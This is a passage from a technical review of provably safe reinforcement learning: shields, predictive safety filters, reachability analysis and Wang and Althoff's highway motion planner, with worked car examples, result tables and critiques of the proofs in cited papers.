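2. The designer describes the tank as a second automaton, called the abstraction. It must allow everything the real tank can do, and it may allow more.
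3. The program combines both automata into a safety game, which for the tank has 602 states. In each round the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if it never reaches the error state.
4. The program solves the game. It starts with all states except the error state and deletes every state from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set in one round. It repeats this until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region.

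The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region. In the tank example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

The winning region is the largest control-invariant set of the finite model, so by the earlier one-step argument, the shield can always offer an action and keeps the game out of the error state forever. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some system consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a risk of failure that no later choice could remove.

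The method needs finitely many states to guarantee that the program finishes. Each round deletes at least one state, so the program takes at most 602 rounds for the tank. With continuous states, the set can keep shrinking forever, which is why Li and colleagues had to stop their similar computation after ten rounds. The method also needs finitely many actions because the program tests them one by one.

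### Putting a grid on states and actions

The most direct way to get a finite model is to divide the continuous states into cells and treat each cell as one state of the game. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) connect cell C to cell C′ under an action if that action can take at least one state in C into C′. The game then includes everything the real system can do, so a shield that wins the game also keeps the real system safe at every future time step.

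The game also includes moves that the real system can't make. Suppose a designer divides the states of the car facing the wall into cells of 1 m by 1 m/s, so that the slowest cells cover speeds from 0 to 1 m/s. With the brakes fully on, a car in one of these cells may roll a few centimetres before it stops, which can be enough to cross into the next cell. The game doesn't record whether the car has stopped, so the environment can treat it as still rolling and repeat the move until the car hits the wall. Every slow cell is therefore unsafe, and so is every other cell, because a car has to pass through a slow cell to stop. Smaller cells don't help unless standstill has its own cell.

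Brorholt and colleagues show the same failure for an object circling an obstacle. They solve it by changing the coordinates so that one axis of the grid is a quantity that stays constant as the system moves. For a bouncing ball, they use its energy. For the car, the margin d − v²/16 stays constant under full braking. On a grid of margin and speed, full braking keeps the car in the same row of cells, so every cell with a non-negative margin is safe, however large the cells are.

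| Task | Actions | Cells in ordinary grid | Cells in new coordinates | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a satellite past obstacles | 3 | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s before, 10 s after |
| Keep a ball bouncing | 2 | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min before, 1.3 s after |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 2 | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s before, 0.2 s after |

All three grids have only two dimensions. The cart and pole have four state variables, but the safety rule concerns only the pole, so the shield's grid can leave out the cart's position and speed.

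These times depend on building the game by simulating selected states from each cell, as Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) do in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. The later work uses the same method. With guaranteed bounds on the ball's motion, the computation takes 41 hours instead of 19 minutes. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that automates the method, also relies on simulation. If the simulations miss a transition, the shield may allow a fatal action, so a shield built this way does not give a hard guarantee.

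A bound on the error between grid points can close this gap. For the car, a program could simulate one step from the middle of each cell, then widen the result by 0.55 m and 0.5 m/s to cover every other starting state in the cell. Actions can be grouped into cells in the same way, and acceleration cells 1 m/s² wide add about 3 mm and 0.05 m/s to the widening. If the widened result touches only cells in the winning region, every acceleration in the acceleration cell is safe, so the agent can choose from a continuous range with a hard guarantee.

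Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use an error bound of this kind for systems with unknown, random dynamics. However, their agents choose from finitely many actions, and their guarantee is probabilistic and covers only a fixed number of steps. They describe the version that updates its shield during learning as a practical template, because their proof doesn't cover repeated updates from the same data.

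The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 divisions per axis, two state variables give 10,000 cells, while the ten variables in Yun and colleagues' quadrotor give 10²⁰. Dividing each of four control inputs into ten would multiply the work by 10,000. According to *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tools that build such finite models automatically often took hours even for simple four-dimensional systems.

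### Solving for a safe action at run time

In Kim and colleagues' method, the designer writes the safety requirements as a logical formula that relates observations to actions. At each time step, a solver inserts the current observation and searches for an action that satisfies the formula. The solver works with real numbers, so the action can be continuous and the method needs no grid.

The solver fails if no such action exists. Kim and colleagues call a set of requirements realizable, and the resulting shield proper, if this can never happen. The offline check described earlier establishes realizability.

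For the car, a rule that only forbids crashing in the next step would fail the check. A car 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s, for example, would need an acceleration of −200 m/s², and its brakes deliver only −8. A better rule is that if the car can stop in time now, it must still be able to after the next step. Full braking always satisfies this rule, so it is realizable. But the rule contains the formula for the stopping distance, so the designer must already know the control-invariant set, and the solver only checks the rule and applies it.

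The collision rules in Kim and colleagues' experiments cover only the next step, so even a realizable set of them doesn't guarantee safety for unlimited time. An agent they labelled unsafe still had a collision rate of 0.01 with the shield on. They attribute this to partial observability, meaning the agent's observations don't reveal the full state.

Speed is the other difficulty. Kim and colleagues set a time limit for the solver but don't report running times per step, and they describe the time needed to find a safe alternative as an open problem. Until someone bounds that time, a car would need a fallback action for any step where the solver finishes too late.

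### Choosing from a menu of safe controllers

The quadcopter agent in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* needs no safety check at run time. It picks from a finite table of feedback controllers, each defined by 14 gains, and the chosen controller computes continuous thrust and torque commands from the quadcopter's state. The agent's choices are safe for unlimited time if every controller in the table keeps the system in the same safe set.

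The published proof does not establish this. For each controller k, it constructs a function of the tracking error z,

V(z) = zᵀP(k)z,

and argues that the controller keeps V below a fixed level. But the matrix P(k) differs between controllers, so each has its own safe set, shaped like an ellipsoid. A state can lie inside one controller's ellipsoid and outside another's, and the argument then fails when the agent switches between them. Switching between two stable controllers can even make a system unstable. A single matrix that works for every controller in the table, if one exists, would repair this step.

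The study also claims that a ball of small tracking errors is safe under every controller that eventually shrinks the errors. This is false in general. If a quadcopter is at the edge of the ball and moving away from its target at constant speed, it leaves the ball before any controller can turn it round.

In simulation, four policies each completed 40 ten-second flights without an unsafe event. One of them picked controllers at random and switched an average of 987 times per flight, compared with 27 for the trained policy. This suggests switching is harmless in this task, but 40 flights without a failure only rule out failure rates above 7% at 95% confidence.

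Even with a correct proof, the agent would still be making a discrete choice. The menu also has to leave out any controller that is unsafe in even one state of the set. For the car, this rules out holding a constant speed because it is unsafe at the edge of the set, although a shield could allow it at 28 m.

### Shields for uncertain models

A shield with a hard guarantee blocks an action even if failure is very unlikely, as in the example of the gate that opens 99 times in 100. Probabilistic shields accept a limited risk.

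A simple shield limits the risk of each action. The software library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) computes the probability of failure if the agent takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold. But the agent doesn't have to behave that safely afterwards. With a threshold of 5%, it could take an action with a 5% risk of immediate failure at every step, and would then be more likely than not to fail within 14 steps. The library works with finite models and finite lists of actions, and users must write their own function to convert continuous observations into the model's states.

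Limiting the total risk is harder. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at junction A or junction B, each junction has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one junction meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. When the car arrives at A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at B, so it must either block a safe policy or risk allowing the one that always crashes. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that start out strict and gradually allow more as they process recorded runs, while keeping the total risk within the limit over an infinite time horizon.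 These shields also need finitely many states and actions.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making the agent declare where it plans to take risks. The agent starts with a risk budget and, before each move, divides it among the possible next states. In the junction example, it could assign all its risk to A and none to B. The shield checks that the expected budget doesn't grow, even under the worst transition probabilities in a given set. The paper proves that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit and that, under certain conditions, the agent loses almost no reward by using the shield.

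They estimate the set of probabilities from samples and, in their experiments, construct it to contain the true values with 95% confidence. Their guarantee therefore isn't hard, although it covers unlimited time. Sampling alone can't make it hard, because hard safety depends on which transitions are impossible, and a transition that never occurs in the samples may be rare rather than impossible. To rule out such transitions with high confidence, the designer must know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for those that are. Their shields also need a finite set of actions and a finite model of the part of the system that matters for safety.

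*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends shielding with an approximate model to continuous tasks, also with probabilistic guarantees. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model of the dynamics. Its shield uses a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's planned risk exceeds its remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action the critic rates safest. The theory assumes finitely many actions, but the tested version handles continuous ones.

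The resulting guarantee limits only the average discounted cost, to at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the initial budget, γ the discount factor for costs and Δ the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, and the cost limits in their six test tasks were 5 or 10. In a continuous space, tests can't establish the critic's largest error, because it may occur in a state that nobody has tried. In the experiments, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training on two running tasks, but on two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary, it did so only after the first few steps.

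## How can a plan of limited length be safe for ever?

A shield needs its set of safe states in advance, and computing that set on a grid is practical only for a few state variables. A planner can start from a much smaller set that is easy to find, such as the states in which the car stands still. At every step, it checks whether the system can still reach this set from its current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) argues that checking one state at a time takes far less computation than verifying all starting states beforehand. This check also suits unfamiliar surroundings, because the obstacles don't have to become extra state variables.

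### Why the rest of the plan is always available

The car is again 27.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the agent selects an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². The filter searches for a plan that starts with this action and ends with the car at a standstill. Accelerating for 0.1 s and then braking fully for about 2.5 s would stop the car 12 cm from the wall, so the filter accepts the action. At the next step, the agent selects a constant speed. The car could then no longer stop in time, so the filter rejects the action and applies the brakes, following the rest of the old plan.

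In general, the designer supplies a terminal safe set, which contains no failure states, and a controller that keeps the system inside it. A plan for a state is a sequence of at most N actions that leads from there to the terminal safe set without entering the failure set. The filter follows three rules:

1. If some plan begins with the agent's proposed action, apply that action and store the rest of the plan.
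2. Otherwise, apply the next action of the stored plan.
3. If no stored actions remain, the system is in the terminal safe set, so apply that set's controller.

The proof that this works for ever is by induction. Suppose the system has a plan a₀, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁ at some step and applies a₀. If the model is correct, the next state is the predicted one, so it is not a failure. The remaining actions a₁, …, aₘ₋₁ still lead to the terminal safe set, so they are a plan for the new state. If none remain, the system is already in the terminal safe set, and the terminal controller keeps it there. A system that starts with a plan therefore has one at every later step and never fails. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

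The proof has four premises:

- The model must be correct. If the brakes deliver 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, the car in the example hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s. When disturbances are possible, the plan has to succeed under all of them.
- The terminal set must stay safe. Standing still in front of a wall is safe indefinitely, but standing still on a railway crossing is not.
- A plan must exist at the start. Bastani assumes that the system starts in the terminal set.
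- The check must finish in time. Bastani treats a check that runs out of time as failed, which triggers the backup.

The safety guarantee does not depend on the horizon N, because a short horizon makes the system slow rather than unsafe. If plans last one second and must end at standstill, the car has 0.9 s to stop after its first action, so it can never exceed 7.2 m/s, however far away the wall is. A larger terminal set removes this limit. With the set d ≥ v²/16, a single step is enough, and the method becomes the invariant-set check described earlier. The designer can choose between computing a larger set beforehand and searching for longer plans during operation.

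### Searching for the closest safe action

The predictive safety filter searches over all plans at once. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, an early version of their work on this filter, state the search as an optimisation problem. If u is the agent's proposal, the filter chooses actions a₀, …, a_N₋₁ to

minimise ‖a₀ − u‖

subject to the model's equations of motion, the limits on states and actions, and the condition that the last state lies in the terminal safe set. Only the first action has to resemble the proposal. The others are there to prove that an escape exists. If the agent requests 3 m/s² at 27.5 m, the filter returns about 1.95 m/s², the largest safe acceleration found earlier.

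Wabersich and Zeilinger require slightly less of the terminal set than the proof above. The set's controller must keep the system safe for ever, but may let it leave the set. A full-length plan might then not exist at the next step, so the filter searches for a plan one step shorter. Such a plan exists because the remainder of the old plan is one.

They also allow for errors in a model learned from data. A small error at each step can add up over the plan, so they tighten the limits more for later steps. The limits at step i shrink by the fraction

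ε × (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)),

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. In their test, ε was 0.02, ρ was 0.99 and plans had 20 steps, so plans had to end within about 62% of the terminal set's limits.

The filter provably keeps the system safe if the model error stays small enough. The guarantee is probabilistic because the error bound is known to hold only with a certain probability. A bound that always held would make the guarantee a hard one.

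The test was a simulated pendulum with two state variables. The agent had to swing it upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. It succeeded after eight episodes without breaking any limits, whereas the same learning method without the filter broke them. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins by simulation instead of deriving them from the theorem, so the proof does not strictly cover this test.

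The numerical solver is another weak point, because a solver for nonlinear problems can fail to find a plan even when one exists. The filter can then replay the stored plan if the model is exact, but with an inexact model it would also need a feedback controller to correct deviations from it. The proof assumes that such a controller exists, but the algorithm never computes it.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation problem for when the first has no solution. It penalises planned states that exceed their limits instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This is useful after an unexpected disturbance, but the system may break its limits on the way back.

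### Simulating one backup policy

Model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation. The program first simulates the agent's proposed action for one step, then a fixed backup policy for up to N steps. If the backup reaches the terminal set without a failure, the state after the agent's action is recoverable and the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over for that step. The running time grows linearly with N, and the agent's action can be any real number because the program tests only the action the agent proposes.

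Bastani builds the backup from a recovery policy, which brings the robot towards rest, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. The recovery policy can be hard braking for a car, or another learned policy for a walking robot. The shield checks every recovery before relying on it, so a poor recovery policy leaves fewer states recoverable but doesn't endanger the robot.

The equilibrium policy does need a proof. A pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a linear feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position in which the controller always keeps the pole. The computation requires polynomial equations of motion, which the cart-pole does not have, so Bastani approximates them with polynomials and acknowledges that the guarantee then does not formally hold.

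In the experiment, a learned policy moved the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The policy was trained on 200-step runs and was safe in tests of that length even without a shield, but in 1,000-step tests almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the shield, it stayed safe in both tests, although it didn't travel as far in the short runs as it did unshielded. Removing the recovery policy left the shield equally safe, but the cart barely moved because it could never leave the region around its resting position.

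Bastani's proof requires known, deterministic dynamics. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. Goodall and Belardinelli argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) that this extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

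Goodall and Belardinelli's own shield learns the dynamics as it runs and allows an action only if the backup succeeds with probability at least 1 − εₜ at step t. The total risk is at most the sum of all the εₜ, so over an unlimited horizon the εₜ must shrink fast enough for that sum to stay finite. If εₜ falls in proportion to 1/t² and the total risk is limited to 1%, then at ten steps a second, εₜ is only about 5 × 10⁻¹² after one hour. The guarantee then depends on the learned model being accurate about extremely rare events. They also assume that the designer already has a backup controller and an invariant set for it, so the dynamics cannot be entirely unknown.

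### Planning a better recovery

A fixed backup policy ignores the agent's task. If a robot heads for an obstacle, the backup stops it, even when there is room to steer around. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a planner that looks for a more useful way out. At each step of training, their algorithm works as follows:

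1. The learned policy proposes an action, and the program checks whether the next state is recoverable with the backup policy. If it is, the agent takes the action.
2. If it is not, the program records a large penalty for that action in the training data.
3. The planner searches for a sequence of n further actions that passes only through recoverable states and earns as much reward as possible. The agent takes the first action in that sequence.
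4. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy acts.
5. The program records what happened and uses it to improve the learned policy.

The planner scores a sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards along the way, γ is the discount factor, and Q is the agent's learned estimate of all later reward. Q lets a short plan take distant goals into account. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may choose a poor route, but the route is still safe because the recoverability check doesn't use Q.

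Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost through recovery actions shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the planning horizon n grows, provided the planner has unlimited time to search. Their experiments used a horizon of five steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so the theorem guarantees little for such short plans.

The experimental results are stronger. Averaging the per-task results from eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic version used its shield 21 times per episode, compared with 90 for the original method. In the hardest task, the robot has to pass through openings in two rotating walls. With the simpler of two motion models, the dynamic version needed 24 interventions per episode and earned a return of 13.0, while the original needed 240 and earned −0.9. The original's backup kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening,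 so the agent rarely got to learn what lay beyond it. Constrained Policy Optimization, the training method discussed earlier, had between 1.7 and 12.1 safety violations per episode across the eight tasks.

These results assume a perfect deterministic model, including the motion of the obstacles. When the shield intervened, planning took 0.4 s per step in unoptimised code. A car at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time, so a real vehicle would need a faster planner or have to use the plain backup while the planner ran.

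### Choosing whole plans instead of single actions

In the Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard of Shao and colleagues, the agent chooses a few real numbers, such as the speed to reach before braking, that specify an entire short trajectory. A conventional controller then follows the trajectory, so the agent doesn't choose motor commands. This keeps the agent's choice continuous but allows most of the safety computation to take place beforehand.

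Before training, a program computes every position the planned trajectories can reach, for all parameter values at once. It stores these positions as zonotopes, one for each short time interval, and records which parameters lead to which positions. It then enlarges the zonotopes to allow for the robot's size and its error in following a plan. During operation, the program uses the agent's parameters to cut each stored set down to the part that belongs to the chosen plan. If any of these parts touches an obstacle, the program samples other parameters and uses the safe ones closest to the agent's choice.

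Every plan ends at rest, so standstill serves as the terminal safe set. The infinite-horizon guarantee then follows from the induction argument, provided that the sampled bound on tracking error discussed earlier holds.

That bound covers the robot only until its plan ends. The robot must then stay where it is, which for a drone means hovering under constant control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly for a related method that learns reachable sets from data. It assumes that the robot can brake to a stop and stay stopped indefinitely. The method's motion model also adds noise at every step. If that noise continued at standstill, a stopped robot could slowly drift into an obstacle, so the assumption must rule out such drift.

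Shao and colleagues tested their method in simulation, with 500 test episodes each for a car that had to drive 500 m among obstacles and a drone that had to fly through a cluttered 100 m tunnel. The table compares the continuous version with a version that gives the agent only a finite list of plans, and with an agent with no safeguard.

| Method | Car: reached goal | Car: stopped safely | Car: collided | Drone: reached goal | Drone: stopped safely | Drone: collided |
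|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous plans | 100% | 0% | 0% | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Finite list of plans | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% | 71.8% | 28.2% | 0% |
| No safeguard | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both safeguarded versions avoided every collision, but the one with a finite list got stuck more often because it had fewer ways past an obstacle. The unprotected drone had learned to crash quickly, since every extra second of flight reduced its reward. On the car task, the safeguard changed only 3.3% of the agent's plans, and planning took 0.058 s on average, within the 2 s available. On the drone task, it changed 90.6% of the plans, so much of the navigation came from the safeguard.

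### Plans without a safe ending

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) compute reachable sets from the full nonlinear model instead of a simplified planning model. Wang and Althoff considered this one of the two works closest to their own.

The method treats the action as an additional state variable that stays constant, then computes the reachable set for all actions together. It represents this set as a polynomial zonotope, which can have curved and non-convex shapes. In one worked example with two inputs, the first coordinate after one second is

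3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β.

All three symbols range from −1 to 1. The values of α₁ and α₂ determine the action, and β covers noise and approximation error. Requiring the system to miss an obstacle for every β gives inequalities in α₁ and α₂ alone, which describe the safe actions. An optimiser then finds the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, a correction called action projection. To avoid an obstacle with flat sides, the system only has to stay beyond one side, so the optimiser also has to choose which one. Problems with this kind of choice can be very slow to solve, but simplified versions took 0.035 to 0.043 s on average in the driving study.

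That study used 2,000 recorded or constructed traffic scenarios. A separate program predicted every position that other road users could reach while obeying the traffic rules. The trained agent collided in 10 scenarios without the shield and in none with it. Kochdumper and colleagues report that the agent reached its goal in 96.25% of scenarios with the shield, up from 95.35% without it.

The shield planned 0.8 s ahead and replanned every 0.4 s. It did not require each plan to end with the car in a terminal safe set, so its guarantee covers only the planned horizon. Zero collisions in 2,000 independent scenarios would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 0.15%.

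Following the rest of an accepted plan is little help if the plan does not end safely. If the earlier car is 16.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a plan to hold that speed for 0.8 s passes, because it covers only 16 m. The car can complete this plan without a collision, but it ends half a metre from the wall, still travelling at 20 m/s.

Without the terminal condition, plans can be shorter, which keeps the reachable sets small and the computation fast, and the car doesn't have to keep a stopping distance that it may never need. Other vehicles usually keep moving, so leaving the condition out does no harm in most traffic scenarios.

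Kochdumper and colleagues suggest two ways to restore the infinite horizon. One is to make every plan end in a safe stop, as Shao and colleagues do. The drone test by Kochdumper and colleagues uses such plans, which last 3 s and return to zero velocity. Their driving study would also need longer plans, because a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within 0.8 s only from speeds up to 6.4 m/s (23 km/h). Since stopping is not enough in moving traffic, the terminal set would also have to account for other vehicles.

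The other suggestion is a fail-safe planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe plan. But no planner could help the car 16.5 m from the wall, because it already needs 25 m to stop. At every step, before accepting an action, the shield must therefore check that a fail-safe plan exists and that it ends in a terminal safe set.

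## How was the gap addressed for automated vehicles in traffic?

On a highway, a plan needs an ending that stays safe while other vehicles keep moving. Wang and Althoff use traffic rules to define such endings and require every plan of their learned planner to reach one. Each planning cycle has five steps:

1. The agent observes the car's own motion, the surrounding vehicles, the road and the goal, and outputs a trajectory for the next 2 s.
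2. A program predicts every position that other road users could occupy in those 2 s without breaking the traffic rules.
3. It computes a set of states in which a plan may safely end.
4. It computes where the car can drive without entering the predicted positions, and extracts corridors that lead to the set of safe endings.
5. An optimiser finds the trajectory closest to the agent's that stays in a corridor and ends in the set.

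The car follows the result for 0.4 s, and then the cycle starts again.

The agent's trajectory has 50 steps of 0.04 s. For each step the agent chooses two real numbers, which control how the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path change. One action therefore consists of 100 real numbers, far too many for a finite list of options. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff had already noted in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* that their discrete lane-changing agent could be extended to continuous actions by converting a sequence of actions into a trajectory, as the 2023 method does.

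### Predicting everything the rules allow

Set-based prediction computes a region that contains every movement another driver could lawfully make. A forecast of only the most likely movements cannot support a hard guarantee, because a driver may do something else. Wang and Althoff compute these regions with CommonRoad's software tool *SPOT*. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) explains how such a prediction works.

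The first restriction is physical. If a vehicle can accelerate by at most a in any direction, after time t it is within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. Koschi and Althoff assume 8 m/s² by default, which gives a radius of 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. With lanes 3.5 m wide, a car in the next lane could reach the middle of ours in 0.94 s. With this restriction alone, a car in dense traffic would hardly ever find room for a 2 s plan.

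Traffic rules make the region smaller. A second restriction keeps each vehicle in lanes it may use, forbids reversing, and limits its speed to 1.2 times the speed limit, which allows for some speeding. A third removes the space that others must leave free around the automated car, since a driver who follows it or merges in front of it has to keep a safe distance. The predicted occupancy is

O = (O_acc ∩ O_lane) without O_safe,

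where O_acc is the region that satisfies the physical limit, O_lane the region that satisfies the lane and speed rules, and O_safe the space that others must leave free. Each restriction removes only movements that are impossible or illegal, so all the lawful ones remain in O. The program computes O for whole time intervals rather than single moments, so a collision cannot hide between two time steps.

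Koschi and Althoff also account for vehicles that the sensors cannot see. Wherever a lane crosses the edge of the field of view, their program places a phantom vehicle that may have any permitted speed. If the car can still find a plan, that plan is safe whether or not a real vehicle is hidden there.

When a driver breaks a rule, the program stops assuming that driver will follow it. A vehicle that accelerates at 9 m/s² gets a new limit of 9.5 m/s², and if a vehicle leaves its permitted lanes, the program then allows for it being anywhere it could physically reach. On test drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff had to raise the acceleration limit for 0.03% of the motor vehicles they predicted, and drop the lane restriction for 2.3% of motor vehicles and 31% of cyclists. Most of these changes came from measurement errors or incomplete maps, such as a missing cycle path, rather than from reckless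 road users.

### Safe endings in moving traffic

The set of safe endings comes from Pek and Althoff's *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. The paper calls a state at time t invariably safe if some trajectory from it avoids the predicted occupancies at every later time. The invariably safe set S_t contains all such states. It plays the same role as Ω*, the largest control-invariant set without failures, but it changes with time because the other vehicles move.

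Pek and Althoff construct the set backwards in time. They start with states in which the vehicle ahead has stopped and the automated car stands behind it in the same lane. The car can stay there indefinitely, and anyone who drives into it is breaking the traffic rules. They then add the states from which the car can reach this position a short time later without a collision, and repeat this for earlier and earlier times. By the induction argument used for plans of limited length, every state they add is invariably safe.

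Computing the whole set takes too long on the road, so Pek and Althoff use an under-approximation. It leaves out some safe states but contains no unsafe ones. Its main part consists of the states in which the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If the car drives at v and the vehicle ahead at v_lead, this distance is

v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) + δv,

or zero if the result is negative. Here a and a_lead are the two vehicles' braking limits and δ is the automated car's reaction time.

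Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 s. The car travels 9 m before its brakes act and another 56.25 m before it stops. The vehicle ahead needs 39.06 m to stop, so the safe distance is 9 + 56.25 − 39.06 ≈ 26.2 m.

Wang and Althoff assume a braking limit of 11.5 m/s² for both vehicles, which reduces the distance to about 21.0 m. If both could brake at only 8 m/s², this distance would be about 5 m too short.

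The planner applies the formula at the end of the 2 s plan, with the vehicle ahead as far back and as slow as the prediction allows. Under the 8 m/s² limit, a vehicle that brakes from 25 m/s for the whole 2 s covers 34 m and slows to 9 m/s. A plan to hold 30 m/s for 2 s therefore passes unchanged only if the present gap is at least 86 m. If the gap is smaller, the optimiser has to slow the car down somewhere in the plan. The car may never drive the later part of the plan, though, because it replans after 0.4 s with new information about whether the vehicle ahead has braked.

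For lane changes, Wang and Althoff also require a safe distance to the vehicle behind in the new lane. In the car's present lane, the following driver is responsible for keeping that distance. Wang and Althoff omit a second part of Pek and Althoff's set, the states from which the car could swerve into another lane, because it takes longer to compute and seemed to add little in their scenarios. Omitting it makes the planner more cautious but does not weaken the guarantee.

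### Finding the nearest safe trajectory

The program next computes the car's own reachable set. It starts from the measured position and speed, with error margins of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. At each step it adds every state that the car could reach and removes those that touch a predicted occupancy or the edge of the road. The positions that remain form the drivable area, which the program stores as rectangles.

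A driving corridor is a connected sequence of these areas, one for each time step, whose last area overlaps the invariably safe set. Several corridors may exist, such as one that keeps the car behind a truck and one that takes it past. The program starts with the corridor whose end is closest to the sideways position the agent was aiming for, and tries the others if that one fails.

Avoiding vehicles is a hard optimisation problem because the car can pass them on different sides. Inside one corridor that choice has already been made, and only a lower and an upper limit on the car's position remain at each step. The optimiser can then

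minimise Σ ‖u_k − u_k^RL‖²,

where u_k^RL is the agent's input at step k and u_k the corrected one. The corrected trajectory must obey the equations of motion and the limits on speed, acceleration and steering, stay in the corridor, and end in the invariably safe set. This is a quadratic program, which means that the objective is quadratic and all constraints are linear. Solvers handle convex problems of this kind quickly and do not get stuck in local optima.

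To keep the constraints linear, Wang and Althoff solve two such programs. The first plans the motion along the road, which fixes the speed at every step. With known speeds, the steering equations become linear, so the second program can plan the sideways motion. However, the second program may have no solution even though a different speed profile would have allowed one.

The set of safe endings also needs adjusting when another vehicle follows, because the limit on how close the car may be to it is a curve that makes the set non-convex. Wang and Althoff cut off the curved part with a straight line, which takes 2 ms and keeps about 92% of the set's area on average. A general-purpose method took 186 ms and kept slightly less of the area.

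### Results on recorded highways

Wang and Althoff tested the method on drone recordings of German highways, which they turned into 2,816 scenarios of 40 s each. In each scenario, they replaced a randomly chosen vehicle with the automated car and set the replaced vehicle's final position as the goal.

They first let the filter correct random actions. This is a demanding test of the filter, because random actions give it no help.

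| Outcome with random actions | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| No feasible plan along the road at the start | 16.48% |
| No feasible plan across the road at the start | 1.13% |
| Collision attributed to another vehicle | 11.51% |
| Goal reached | 23.79% |
| Time ran out | 47.09% |

They then dropped the scenarios in the first row, which left 2,352. They used 70% of these for training and the rest for testing. During training, the filtered agent never caused a collision and never left the road. An unfiltered agent with the same vehicle model crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training. The filtered agent also learned much faster.

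In the dropped scenarios, the planner could not find a provably safe plan from positions that human drivers had been in. Some of the drivers were probably following too closely, and in other cases the approximations may have been too cautious. The infinite-horizon proof requires a safe plan to start from, so an automated car that took over from a human driver in such a position would have no guarantee until it had opened up enough space.

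The filter was also too slow. One cycle took 473 ms on average, although the car is supposed to replan every 400 ms. Predicting the other vehicles took 185 ms, and finding the corridors along the road took 107 ms. Wang and Althoff describe their guarantees as real-time and expect to save time by removing the Python interfaces between the program's parts. That seems realistic, because Koschi and Althoff's C++ version of the prediction took 10 ms on average in a test vehicle, also for a 2 s horizon. With prediction that fast, the whole cycle would take about 300 ms.

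Even with an average below 400 ms, some cycles would exceed the limit. A late result is not dangerous in itself, because the car can continue with its previous plan, which ends in a safe state. However, the car then reacts later to new opportunities, and if cycles are often late, it will drive more cautiously than necessary.

### What legal safety leaves out

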